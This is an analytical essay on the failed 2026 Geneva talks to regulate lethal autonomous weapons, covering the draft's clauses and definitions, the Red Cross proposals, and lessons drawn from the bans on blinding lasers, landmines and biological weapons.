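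The last session ran overnight until just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s account, attributes the failure to Russian objections. Jurist also names the United States. The consensus rule makes it hard to tell how much each contributed, because once one state objects, others that dislike a proposal can keep quiet.

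The conference adopted a two-year mandate for the expert group "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons. The group is to meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Because the mandate requires consensus, any party that objected to a treaty in November can object again at the end.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Stop Killer Robots had said before the conference that a mandate without a specified outcome would be "a meaningless waste of resources", and Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, judged the consensus minimal. The Swiss are right that an instrument is more than a set of elements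 for one. But the group had already spent three years drafting text without deciding its legal force, and the new mandate lets it continue this way for two more. In September the Austrian delegate had warned that another mandate merely to deliberate would not resolve what the group had failed to resolve in its last week.

### What the draft covers, stage by stage

This section compares two versions of the draft. The first is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, which the group had provisionally accepted. The second is the final report the group adopted on 4 September 2026. The table sorts the December clauses by the stage of the decision they affect.

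| Stage | December 2025 | Changes by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | States should begin legal reviews while they study a new weapon | Legal reviews stay, with wording adjusted to states' differing obligations |
| Design and development | Developers must take the prohibitions and control measures into account; states should test the weapons and reduce bias | The reference to design and development is gone |
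| Production | States shall refrain from making or stockpiling weapons that no one can use lawfully | Deleted |
| Transfer | The same test applies to sales and other transfers | Deleted |
| Deployment | States should train operators and keep a responsible chain of command | Broadly kept |
| Use | Bans on attacking civilians, on indiscriminate weapons and on weapons whose effects no one can anticipate and limit; human judgement and control over each operation | The restriction to military objects is gone, and so is the demand for predictable and reliable systems |

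The prohibitions on use are also worded more firmly than the measures that would give people control over a weapon, which states only "should" ensure.

The December clause on manufacture covered making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring autonomous weapons, but only those that "cannot be used in compliance" with the law of war. It made an exception for the few weapons that a state needs for training and for working out countermeasures. A single lawful use is enough to take a weapon outside the clause. For example, a drone that searches for military vehicles and attacks those it finds might hit a bus in a town, but its attack could be lawful in a stretch of desert that holds only enemy armour. A company could therefore build, stockpile and sell that drone, or fifty drones that divide the vehicles among themselves. Even the makers of Russia's V2U, whose software was reportedly trained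 to recognise people, could argue that it has a lawful use in parts of the front that civilians have left.

The clause did exclude any weapon with no lawful use anywhere, such as one that attacks whatever moves and that nobody can confine to an area. Existing law already forbids using such a weapon, and few armies would want one.

In den Bosch removed the clause on 3 September, with a day and a half of the talks left. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's session, records his reasons. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, but replacing it with "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. He thought the clause could return in later negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the deletion but did not block the text over it.

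Armenia wanted the report to address another gap, the risk that buyers pass autonomous weapons on to others. The December clause would have done little about this, because its test did not consider who might end up with the weapon. Under that test, a drone that a trained army can use lawfully would be no harder to sell to a buyer likely to pass it on to a militia.

So the deletion mattered more in principle than in practice. It removed the only instruction to states not to make or sell certain weapons. On 4 September Türkiye went further and put on record its understanding that the report does not affect legitimate "research, development and industrial activities" or require anyone to share source code or training data. If other states read the report the same way, outsiders will have no right to see the software that determines what a weapon attacks.

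### The cuts of the last night

*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats made further changes to the text in the final 15 hours, deleting the requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (IBTimes UK, 2026) adds that human review of targets selected by AI was also removed.

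Anonymous sources deserve some caution, but other evidence fits this account. The July draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On 3 September the chair told delegates that he had kept the paragraph and clarified it, although some states did not accept its terms as part of the law of war. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) listed predictability, ethics, and design and development among what was missing from the final report, and also pointed to the United States and Russia. A week later the Austrian delegate complained, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

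When In den Bosch presented the final report, he described a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is weaker than requiring the weapon to be predictable, because a commander may understand that a drone misidentifies one vehicle in ten without being able to predict which one.

In March, Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that Belgium had warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". When every state can veto the whole document, the easiest way to finish on time is to remove whatever anyone dislikes. By September, most delegations, including Switzerland, Belgium and Brazil, were defending a text they considered too weak, because they feared losing more of it.

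### Which machines count

The final report's definition covers any set of weapons and other technical parts "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by the operator.

The definition depends on what a system is capable of doing. On 4 September In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that it does not depend on the system's intended purpose, and that the group had considered proposals to make it do so and not adopted them. A manufacturer therefore can't exclude a drone by describing it as remotely controlled if its software can also find and attack targets alone. The war in Ukraine would otherwise have made that excuse very convenient, since the same onboard computer can run lock-on or a full search for targets.

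The December text had required the components to be "functionally integrated". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari argues that dropping this phrase matters, although the chair said the meaning was the same. A launcher is integrated with its missile because someone designed them to work together. In a network, one sensor may detect a possible target, another may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Sari writes that under the new wording it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. Equipment that is not itself a weapon might count as part of one because it could pass on useful data.

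The looser wording is mostly an improvement for groups of machines, because an army cannot escape the definition by splitting the work among them. If one drone finds a truck and another destroys it, the two together meet the definition even though neither does alone.

A swarm might also fall outside the definition if it is sent against a "specific group of targets", which the chair explained the report treats differently from a category of targets. A drone that hunts for a category, such as tanks, chooses its own targets and is therefore an autonomous weapon under the definition. A specific group is one that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves. A swarm that an officer sends against a particular armoured column therefore appears to be excluded, even if the drones decide among themselves which vehicle each will hit and when. Excluding it is reasonable when the column is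 in view and the flight takes two minutes. After an hour, the column may have scattered, and the drones would need some way of deciding which vehicles had belonged to it.

### Limits on groups of machines

Nothing in the December text is specifically about groups, but several of its measures for human judgement and control bear on them.

Under the text, states should limit the scale of an operation, including the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a system can carry out on its own. The text gives no figures, so one square kilometre for ten minutes and a whole province for a week would both count as limits. The remaining test is whether the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects. It is also unclear whether a group counts as one system or several. A limit of ten attacks per system would allow forty networked drones ten attacks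 in total if they count as one system, but four hundred if each drone counts separately.

States should also ensure that a system cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including through machine learning while it operates. This measure would stop drones sent to attack artillery from switching to trucks. It is less clear whether it would stop a drone from taking over the search area of another that has crashed. Any group that divides tasks must adjust its plans constantly, and a rule that treated every adjustment as a change of mission would in effect ban groups. Türkiye recorded a permissive reading of the corresponding paragraph in September. Under this reading, the system may act autonomously within parameters that a person authorised beforehand, including "for self-protection and navigation". Navigation is harmless enough, but a group permitted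 to protect itself might attack someone who shoots at it, even though no commander had listed that person as a target.

Under the measure on deactivation, states should make sure that someone can switch the weapon off in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. An army whose enemy jams its radio links could therefore comply with a timer alone. This is a sensible rule for a jammed battlefield, and it would rule out some of the behaviour that Beskrestnov described over Kyiv, where a jammed drone running one program strikes anywhere. But a timer only limits how long the weapon is dangerous. If a school bus arrives in the eleventh minute of a twenty-minute mission, a commander who sees it still has no way to call the drones back.

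The December list also included a measure to keep weapons within a defined perimeter and use them only against military objects. The July draft listed four measures instead of five and dropped the restriction to military objects.

### The Red Cross proposal

In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, proposed two additions in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The more ambitious one would prohibit states from developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording resembles the definition in the 1997 landmine treaty. Unlike the December clause on manufacture, this prohibition would apply even to a weapon that has some lawful uses.

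The Red Cross gives three reasons. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using such a weapon would not risk breaking the law, since the machine would have to recognise civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It expects police forces would acquire the weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. And it fears that armed groups and criminals would get hold of them, as they have with other weapons.

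The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops and stop being one when they get off. A machine that identified the bus as a target in the morning might still strike it in the afternoon, after the troops have left.

Both additions are needed. A ban on targeting people would, on its own, still let an army build drones that attack every car on a road, even with people inside. V2U drones reportedly attacked vehicles and a market in the village of Velykyi Burluk, and a rule about people alone would have covered only part of those attacks.

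States in a war like the one in Ukraine can object that enemy infantry are lawful targets. Where few civilians remain, an army may see no reason to give up a weapon that works against enemy soldiers. The Red Cross can answer that soldiers surrender at the front too. That answer seems right, but it gives an army under attack little incentive to give up the weapon first.

The ban would also be hard to monitor, because an engineer can take "person" off the list of things a drone recognises and put it back with an update. Even so, the Red Cross wording is a clear instruction for engineers and officials, because a team knows whether it is training software to find people. By contrast, most teams would ask their lawyers whether a weapon could ever have a lawful use.

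Earlier versions of the chair's text had already contained the restriction to military objects. The Red Cross considered the July draft strong enough to start negotiations and did not make its support conditional on either addition. Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, the group asked for the recommendations on testing and legal review to become binding.

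### Is existing law enough?

The United States and Russia both hold that existing law suffices, as ThePrint reported in March. Russia accepts that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that human control helps ensure compliance, but wants to leave the form of that control to each state. On 3 September, the American delegate was satisfied with the draft's overall approach and said the main work left was to make sure it stated legal principles correctly, since delegations belong to different treaties. Türkiye, which is not a party to the 1977 protocol that contains many of the rules on targeting, insisted that "must" in the report refers only to obligations a state already has.

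This position has some merit. Much of the December text repeats rules that would apply anyway. The law of war already forbids attacks on civilians and the use of indiscriminate weapons, and the text's statement that the law governs weapons "of the future" echoes the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion. A careless paraphrase can also do damage, because lawyers may later read it as creating a new duty or narrowing an old one. The word "predictable" is a fair example, since no weapon is entirely predictable and the law has never set a threshold for how predictable one must be.

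But the measures on area, duration, changes of mission and deactivation do more than repeat existing law. Existing law requires commanders to take feasible precautions but leaves them to work out what those are. Armies have had decades to do this for rifles and aircraft. Each army will decide for itself what precautions to take with a group of drones out of radio contact, and the last section showed how jamming affects such decisions. An army that adds a recall signal or a short timer gives up attacks that its enemy may still carry out. It has much more reason to accept this disadvantage if its enemy is under the same rule than if every state chooses its own form of control.

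In den Bosch told Reuters that supporters of new rules also see a gap in accountability, because the law puts obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. In response, the December text affirms that people remain responsible for their decisions about the weapons. But neither the text nor existing law identifies who is responsible when an engineer, an officer and a software update all contribute to one death.

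The states that consider existing law sufficient spent the last night removing words from the draft, which they would have had little reason to do if the draft added nothing to that law. Their legal worries may be sincere, but they are reasons for better wording, and nothing as strong replaced the words that were removed.

### A treaty without the main military powers

States that want a binding treaty could write one outside the Geneva talks. A group of governments could call its own conference, as those behind the landmine treaty did in the 1990s, or the General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear ban. SIPRI (2025) said that states would have to decide at the end of 2026 whether to extend, adapt or replace the existing forums. In November they extended the one in Geneva.

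Some supporters of a treaty had given up on the convention long before. The essay *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned* argued that the convention could not deliver "any agreement under current consensus rules". That was too pessimistic, because the expert group adopted a substantive report in September with every party's consent. But the essay has so far been right that the convention would not produce a binding treaty.

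Negotiators could write a much stronger text outside the consensus rule. They could restore the clause on manufacture, replace the current weak test with the ban proposed by the Red Cross on developing weapons that target people, and finish within a year or two. Opinion polls suggest that many governments would have their voters' support. Løvold cites a survey in which 94 per cent of British respondents favoured a treaty to control AI weapons, although the survey's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for such a treaty.

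The treaty's drawback is that it would leave out major developers of these weapons. Russia would not join, and very probably neither would the United States or Israel. A country under attack from autonomous drones would be very unlikely to give up its own while the attacker kept building them. As with the nuclear ban, many states could sign the treaty without it affecting many weapons.

Not all of the 163 states that voted for the October resolution would join either. They asked for negotiations inside the convention, and Britain told the September meeting that the convention was "uniquely suited" to the work. Allies of the United States would also have to consider whether they could still fight alongside American forces that use the weapons. The 98 states on the campaign's list are a more realistic starting point, though some of those were only open to the idea.

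Such a treaty could still affect people who build the weapons, because a member state could forbid its companies to supply the motors, chips or targeting software that a machine community depends on. Its effect would depend on which states joined. If the main producers of drone parts were members, the treaty would matter to Russia whether or not Russia signed it. A treaty among states that produce no drone parts would have to rely on its influence on opinion.

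The possibility that states will pursue a treaty elsewhere also affects the talks in Geneva, because it weakens each state's veto. Russia has called discussions in other forums "counterproductive", which suggests it would rather keep the subject where it can object. Belgium warned before the conference that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would reduce confidence in the convention. The seven-state bloc could use the next two years to draft a protocol in Geneva and line up signatories for the same text elsewhere. A state that objected in 2028 would then stay out of the treaty but couldn't stop the others from adopting it. It is uncertain whether the military powers would compromise in response. They might decide they can tolerate a treaty that doesn't apply to them, as the nuclear powers have.

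## Two earlier bans: blinding lasers and landmines

States prohibited blinding lasers in 1995, when a few armies had developed them but none relied on them. Two years later they prohibited antipersonnel landmines, which armies all over the world already had. Campaigners use both bans as models for a ban on autonomous weapons. They cite the laser ban as proof that states can ban a weapon before it spreads, and the landmine ban as proof that a ban can change behaviour even when the biggest military powers do not join.

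Each lesson is partly right. But armies gave up very little under the laser ban, and five of Russia's neighbours have left the landmine treaty since December 2025 because they decided they needed mines. Autonomy is already more useful in war than blinding lasers ever were, and an army can restore it to a drone much faster than it can rebuild a stock of mines.

### How the laser ban came about

A blinding laser needs little power because the eye concentrates incoming light about 100,000 times, so a beam too weak to harm skin can destroy the centre of the retina (Haystead, 1997, *Optical warfare*).

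In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Louise Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, describes what followed in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). A few states that were interested in the weapons objected, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. The Red Cross then held four meetings of experts, partly to answer the argument that it is better to be blinded than killed.

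The opportunity to ban blinding lasers came from a review of the Conventional Weapons Convention, which France had called for in order to tighten the convention's rules on landmines. Sweden lobbied until the review's mandate left room for a new protocol. At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers and only the United States opposed having one at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The conference was likely to require consensus, so American opposition alone could have stopped the protocol.

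Two products then made the danger look real. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, and its leaflet listed injuring an enemy's eyes among the device's main uses. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, or LCMS, a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people permanently from up to a kilometre away. In May Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser programmes. Fifty-one members of Congress signed a letter in favour of a ban, and the Pentagon reviewed its position. On 1 September Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind permanently and backed negotiations. The conference, which had set aside only four half-days for the protocol, adopted it six weeks later.

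A consensus forum produced a ban within a year because the one state that opposed it changed its mind. This is only somewhat encouraging for the present talks in Geneva, where several states object and one of them is using the weapons in a war.

### What the protocol prohibits

The protocol prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses, whether as their only combat function or as "one of their combat functions". The wording about functions settled a dispute over the word "specifically". France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have let a manufacturer escape the ban by giving the weapon a second purpose. The American delegates said that a laser would be covered even if blinding was only one of its functions. Doswald-Beck reports that the Red Cross urged the negotiators to write this meaning into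 the text, and they did.

The parties also may not transfer such weapons to anyone. The text does not mention production, so a party may build and store weapons that it may not use or transfer. Ten states wanted to prohibit production, but four objected that a ban would require a system for verifying compliance, which there was no time to negotiate. An Austrian proposal that parties should at least consult one another about compliance also failed, mostly for lack of time.

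Other military lasers remain legal. Armies must take feasible precautions against blinding people with rangefinders and target designators, but the ban does not cover incidental blinding, including when an army uses a laser against optical equipment. However, a laser aimed at binoculars does not damage them and blinds the person looking through them. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could call that incidental, but a government that wanted to use such a laser could cite the exception's wording.

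### Which programmes ended

The Pentagon ordered the Army to stop LCMS on 5 October 1995, while the conference was still in session. The Army had spent $23 million on it and planned to spend $17 million more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*. Norinco appears to have taken its laser off the market. US Special Operations Command also withdrew a laser gun called Dazer, but its spokesman says in The Roanoke Times' *Laser Gun Blinds, Is Forbidden* that the decision came before Perry's announcement and was not a direct result of it.

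Other programmes survived in a different form. The Army kept the part of LCMS that finds enemy optics by their reflections, and planned to buy 249 low-powered devices based on it. It limited Stingray, a laser for armoured vehicles, to detecting optics rather than attacking them. But when the protocol took effect in July 1998, Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs Blinding Laser Weapon Ban Becomes International Law* (1998) warned that the military seemed to be converting some of the old weapons, including Saber 203, into "dazzlers", which are meant to blind only temporarily. Developers were offering similar lasers to the police.

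The two kinds overlap, because a laser that dazzles someone at a distance will blind them permanently at close range. Myron Wolbarsht, a Duke University specialist whom Haystead quotes, thought that armies could reliably cause temporary blindness only under ideal conditions. So the ban stopped weapons whose makers openly intended them to blind, but mostly left alone other weapons capable of blinding.

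Supporters of this precedent tend to overstate how fully the ban preempted the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a memo that urges states to treat autonomous weapons in the same way, claims that nobody ever produced blinding lasers or used them in war, but Norinco had one for sale. Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters* describes a 1987 CIA report alleging that Soviet forces had deliberately blinded people on at least two occasions. British warships carried a laser to dazzle pilots in the early 1980s, and Haystead repeats a claim that it may have caused Argentina to lose three aircraft in the Falklands War. The evidence for these episodes is thin, but it is enough to make "never used" too strong. The narrower claim that parties have complied with the ban has held up better. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding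 Lasers is Poor Precedent*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof wrote that she could find no violation by any party in the twenty years after 1995.

### Why armies gave the lasers up

One explanation is that the lasers weren't much good. The Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, said that LCMS had little real value and that its backpack was so heavy the soldier could carry nothing else. The Army had cancelled an earlier blinding laser, C-CLAW, more than a decade before, when no treaty was in prospect. NZPA-AP's *Blinding-ray cancelled* reports that C-CLAW had apparently ranked too low among the Army's research projects. By some estimates that Human Rights Watch cites, the United States spent more than $400 million on such weapons without fully fielding one.

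Poor performance doesn't explain the timing, though. The Army hoped to begin full production of LCMS in June 1995, and the backpack was just as heavy then. The politics changed between June and October. John Gresham, an Army manager responsible for this kind of equipment, blamed the "public stigma" of laser weapons and insisted that the Army had never meant LCMS for use against people. Both men had an interest in their version, since Bacon could present the cancellation as no great loss and Gresham could defend the product. Most likely, public pressure forced a decision and the Pentagon gave way because it had little to lose by cancelling LCMS.

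Militaries gave up little when blinding lasers were banned, partly because so many other uses of lasers remained legal. Soldiers could still measure distances and mark targets with lasers, and US forces later used dazzlers in Iraq. Soldiers could even kill someone with a laser, though they could not use one designed to blind permanently, a distinction that Crootof calls "morally bizarre".

Armies also had reason to fear that others would acquire the weapon. The Red Cross told the conference that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Experts at an earlier Red Cross meeting had estimated that other countries would catch up with the rich ones within 20 or 30 years. A ban therefore protected American soldiers too, and when Bacon's department cancelled LCMS, it spoke of stopping the spread of "a new and dangerous weapon".

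No army has faced defeat for lack of blinding lasers, so the protocol banning them, unlike the landmine treaty, has never had to restrain a government that badly wanted to break it.

### Is a landmine an autonomous weapon?

The victim of an antipersonnel mine sets it off, usually by stepping on it. The soldier who laid it may be a hundred miles away by then, or dead, and nobody decides to attack that particular person. In this respect a mine is a very simple autonomous weapon. Its sensor is a pressure plate, and its target is anything heavy enough to set it off. Mines also show the danger of a long delay between a human decision and its effect. A commander may judge correctly that only enemy soldiers will cross a field this week, but a farmer may still step on a mine there ten years later and lose a leg.

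Whether a landmine legally counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the definition. If the test is whether a weapon attacks without an operator triggering it, mines are included. If the weapon must also identify and select its target, they arguably are not, because a pressure plate cannot tell a soldier from a child. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) proposed a definition in which the weapon acts on "conclusions derived from gathered information", which an ordinary mine does not do. Drafters also have a practical reason to leave mines out. Mines already have their own treaties, and a state that has refused to give them up would be even less willing to sign a text on autonomous weapons that covered them.

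The exclusion makes sense for drafting, but it can hide how much landmines and autonomous weapons have in common. Arguments that a machine must not kill a person without a human decision also apply to landmines, and most governments have accepted a ban on those.

### What the landmine treaty achieved

The 1995 conference that agreed on lasers failed to agree on mines. In 1996 it adopted an amended protocol that still allowed mines under certain conditions. For example, mines laid outside a marked and guarded area had to destroy themselves after a set time. Governments that wanted stricter rules wrote the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 outside the convention. According to Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, the treaty outlaws the production, use, storage and transfer of antipersonnel mines that their victims set off. It covers the stages that the laser protocol did not cover.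 Parties must also destroy their stockpiles, clear mined land and help survivors.

The treaty had 166 parties at its peak. Five have since left and Lebanon has joined, leaving 162, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The parties have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the British mine-clearance charity MAG, reports that 163 square kilometres of land were cleared and 115,000 antipersonnel mines destroyed in 2025.

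Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). About 84% of them were civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. That fits Myanmar, which had the most casualties (1,891) and where both the army and its opponents lay mines. It fits Syria less well, because the 1,602 casualties there were largely people returning home after the fall of the Assad government to land still containing mines and shells from the war. The yearly total is therefore a poor measure of whether parties to the landmine treaty are complying with it, since it includes casualties from old mines and ordinary shells, as well as casualties in countries that never joined.

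The behavior of countries outside the treaty is a better sign of its influence. Landmine Monitor (2024), the yearly survey of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, counted 33 states that had not joined. It found that only four of them used mines between mid-2023 and October 2024: Myanmar, Russia, Iran and North Korea. No country had voted against the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty until Russia did in 2023. Before then, even governments that kept their mines apparently preferred not to defend them in public.

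It is hard to say how much of this restraint comes from the treaty, because many of the 33 had no war in which mines would have been much use. The norm did little to restrain those that did have such a war. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. The United States, which never joined either, decided in November 2024 to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a treaty member. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) describes mine survivors protesting against the decision at the treaty's review conference, then meeting in Cambodia. Armed groups in a dozen other countries, including Colombia and Togo, also kept laying mines. The stigma seems to restrain governments that could use mines but can manage without them.

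### The withdrawals and Ukraine's suspension

A country can leave the landmine treaty by giving six months' notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. The Arms Control Association calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The five governments cited the "security situation in our region", meaning Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Finland said it had reassessed its defence needs but remained committed to the treaty's humanitarian aims, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*.

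Their military argument is that Russia is not a party to the treaty and uses mines on a large scale, and that a small army with a long border wants anything that slows an attacker down. Poland and Finland now plan to manufacture millions of mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026).

UN officials and many delegations criticised the withdrawals, and Human Rights Watch asked governments to be "loud and clear" in condemning them. These objections are mainly moral and political, because the treaty gives every party the right to leave. Ukraine's move also drew a legal objection. According to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025), Ukraine announced on 29 June 2025 that it was leaving, but in July it formally notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. Leaving would not have freed it from the treaty during the war, because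 a country that is at war when its six-month notice period ends stays bound until the war ends. The treaty does not provide for suspension either, so Landmine Monitor (2025) calls the move unlawful, as does the research group Mine Action Review in a report that ReliefWeb's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) summarises.

Ukraine was using mines before the suspension. At UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), the Monitor's editors said they had been reporting new use by Ukrainian forces since 2022. The negotiators in 1997 had foreseen that a country under attack would want to withdraw, and wrote a rule against it. The rule made Ukraine's conduct illegal but did not prevent it. A ban on weapons that lapses whenever a war begins would be worth very little, though it is difficult to blame a government for wanting the same weapon as its invader.

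The treaty did make rearmament slower and more public. The five countries that left had to give six months' notice, and because the treaty had required them to destroy their stocks, they must now buy mines or build factories. Journalists and neighbouring governments can watch them do it. A ban on use and transfer alone, like the laser protocol, would have let them keep their mines.

### How far the lessons apply to autonomous weapons

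The comparison with lasers is strongest on timing. *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law* (2020) observes that governments lose influence over a technology once it is cheap and widely available, and treats the laser ban as one of the few cases where they acted early enough. They are probably too late for autonomous weapons. Russia and Ukraine already use large numbers of drones that can lock on to a target, and some of these would need only different software to search for targets themselves.

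Crootof already doubted the comparison in 2015. She drew on her own research and that of another law professor, Sean Watts, to list twelve traits that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. For instance, the weapon is ineffective, armies have not yet adopted it, or others can identify violations. She found that only one trait, pressure from campaigners, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also thought a specific treaty unlikely, chiefly because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be. The war in Ukraine has since removed some of that uncertainty, in a way that makes a ban harder to obtain.

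The list deserves some scepticism. States have banned few weapons, and with twelve traits to choose from it is easy to explain any result afterwards. Most governments gave up landmines even though mines lacked several of these traits, since armies everywhere had them and thought them effective. A weapon's usefulness can also matter again later. In 2025 Finland and Poland came to think they were more likely to need mines, though they had learned nothing new about the weapons themselves.

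The first difference with autonomous weapons is that armies already need what autonomy gives them. A blinding laser did little that a rifle could not, but a drone that finds its own target can keep attacking when its signals are jammed. A ban on all autonomous weapons would require countries at war to give up attacks they are making now.

Autonomy also has far more uses than blinding. The laser ban had to leave dangerous lasers in service, and Haystead lists a type of tank rangefinder that can injure the naked eye from ten miles away. This has done the ban little harm, because a crew uses a rangefinder to measure the distance to its target and has little reason to aim it at people's eyes. But a crew whose drone has lock-on has a reason to let it search for targets, because the enemy is jamming it. Any rule that permits lock-on therefore leaves armies with most of the means to break it and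 a strong motive to do so. The laser protocol's phrase "one of their combat functions" would be worth copying, since it would cover a drone that has a search mode even if its crew normally uses lock-on.

The greatest difficulty with banning autonomous weapons is that the forbidden function is software. People can find, photograph and count mines. The Monitor has identified at least thirteen types of antipersonnel mine in the Ukraine war, and it used pictures that Russian forces had posted online to learn about some of the mines that Russia drops from drones. No photograph shows whether a drone's software waited for an operator to mark the target. Rearming would also be much quicker. A country that left a treaty on autonomous weapons, or quietly ignored it, could restore the forbidden function to thousands of drones with an update, without needing a factory or giving six months of warning.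 Its enemies know this, so they would have less reason to trust the treaty.

*Precedent for Preemption* answers that the case for banning the weapons is stronger because they are revolutionary. That is a good reason to want a ban, but it doesn't make governments more likely to accept or obey one.

The choice of argument for a ban also matters, because some arguments can weaken as technology improves. The campaign against blinding lasers relied partly on the claim that nothing could restore a blinded soldier's sight, and a critic writing in Just Security objects that medicine is making this less true. Better software may similarly weaken the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, but it would not weaken the argument that a person should make the decision to kill.

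Some lawyers have drawn a more modest lesson from landmines. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) takes the 1996 protocol as its model rather than the total ban of 1997. Russia, China and the United States accepted the protocol but refused the ban, and the protocol's self-destruct rule resembles the timers in the Geneva draft. But the protocol permits landmines, so armies keep their stocks and factories, and in a war only their own discipline prevents them from using unlawful mines.

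The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is the current proposal closest to the successful ban on blinding lasers. It is narrow, it draws on widespread revulsion, and armies could still attack soldiers with piloted drones, though jamming makes those drones unreliable. To accept the ban, a government that expected to be invaded would have to believe it could stop the attacking soldiers without autonomous weapons, and Finland and Poland have just decided that they need landmines.

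## The biological weapons ban and the problem of inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs depending on their intended use, because the same microbes and fermentation tanks can produce vaccines or weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and joined it, but secretly expanded its weapons programme, which no inspectors had the right to examine. A ban on autonomous weapons would face much the same difficulty, since a drone that waits for a person to choose its target can be physically identical to one that doesn't.

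States can regulate an intention if acting on it leaves evidence that outsiders can check. The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines its ban by purpose, but its parties must declare what they have and let inspectors visit plants to check the declarations. Inspectors probably cannot prove that a drone lacks a forbidden function. An army could, however, keep proof that a person ordered each attack, and two physicists have worked out how to seal that proof against later changes. An army at war is much more likely to be able to do this than to agree to it.

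### Nixon's renunciation

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would keep only defensive research. Three months later he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that bacteria and other living things produce.

President Nixon gave up a working arsenal when he renounced offensive biological weapons. According to the National Defense University's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, the Army had a laboratory in Maryland, a test site in Utah and a factory in Arkansas that loaded agents into bombs and spray tanks. It had two kinds of bacteria for killing people (those that cause anthrax and tularemia), three agents for making people too ill to fight, and two fungi for destroying wheat and rice.

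The decision began inside the government. The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* lists a request from Defense Secretary Melvin Laird for an immediate review, which Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, then recommended to the president. The review took six months and concluded that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Nixon called their consequences "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable". Wind can carry spores away from their target, and an epidemic can spread back to the army that started it.

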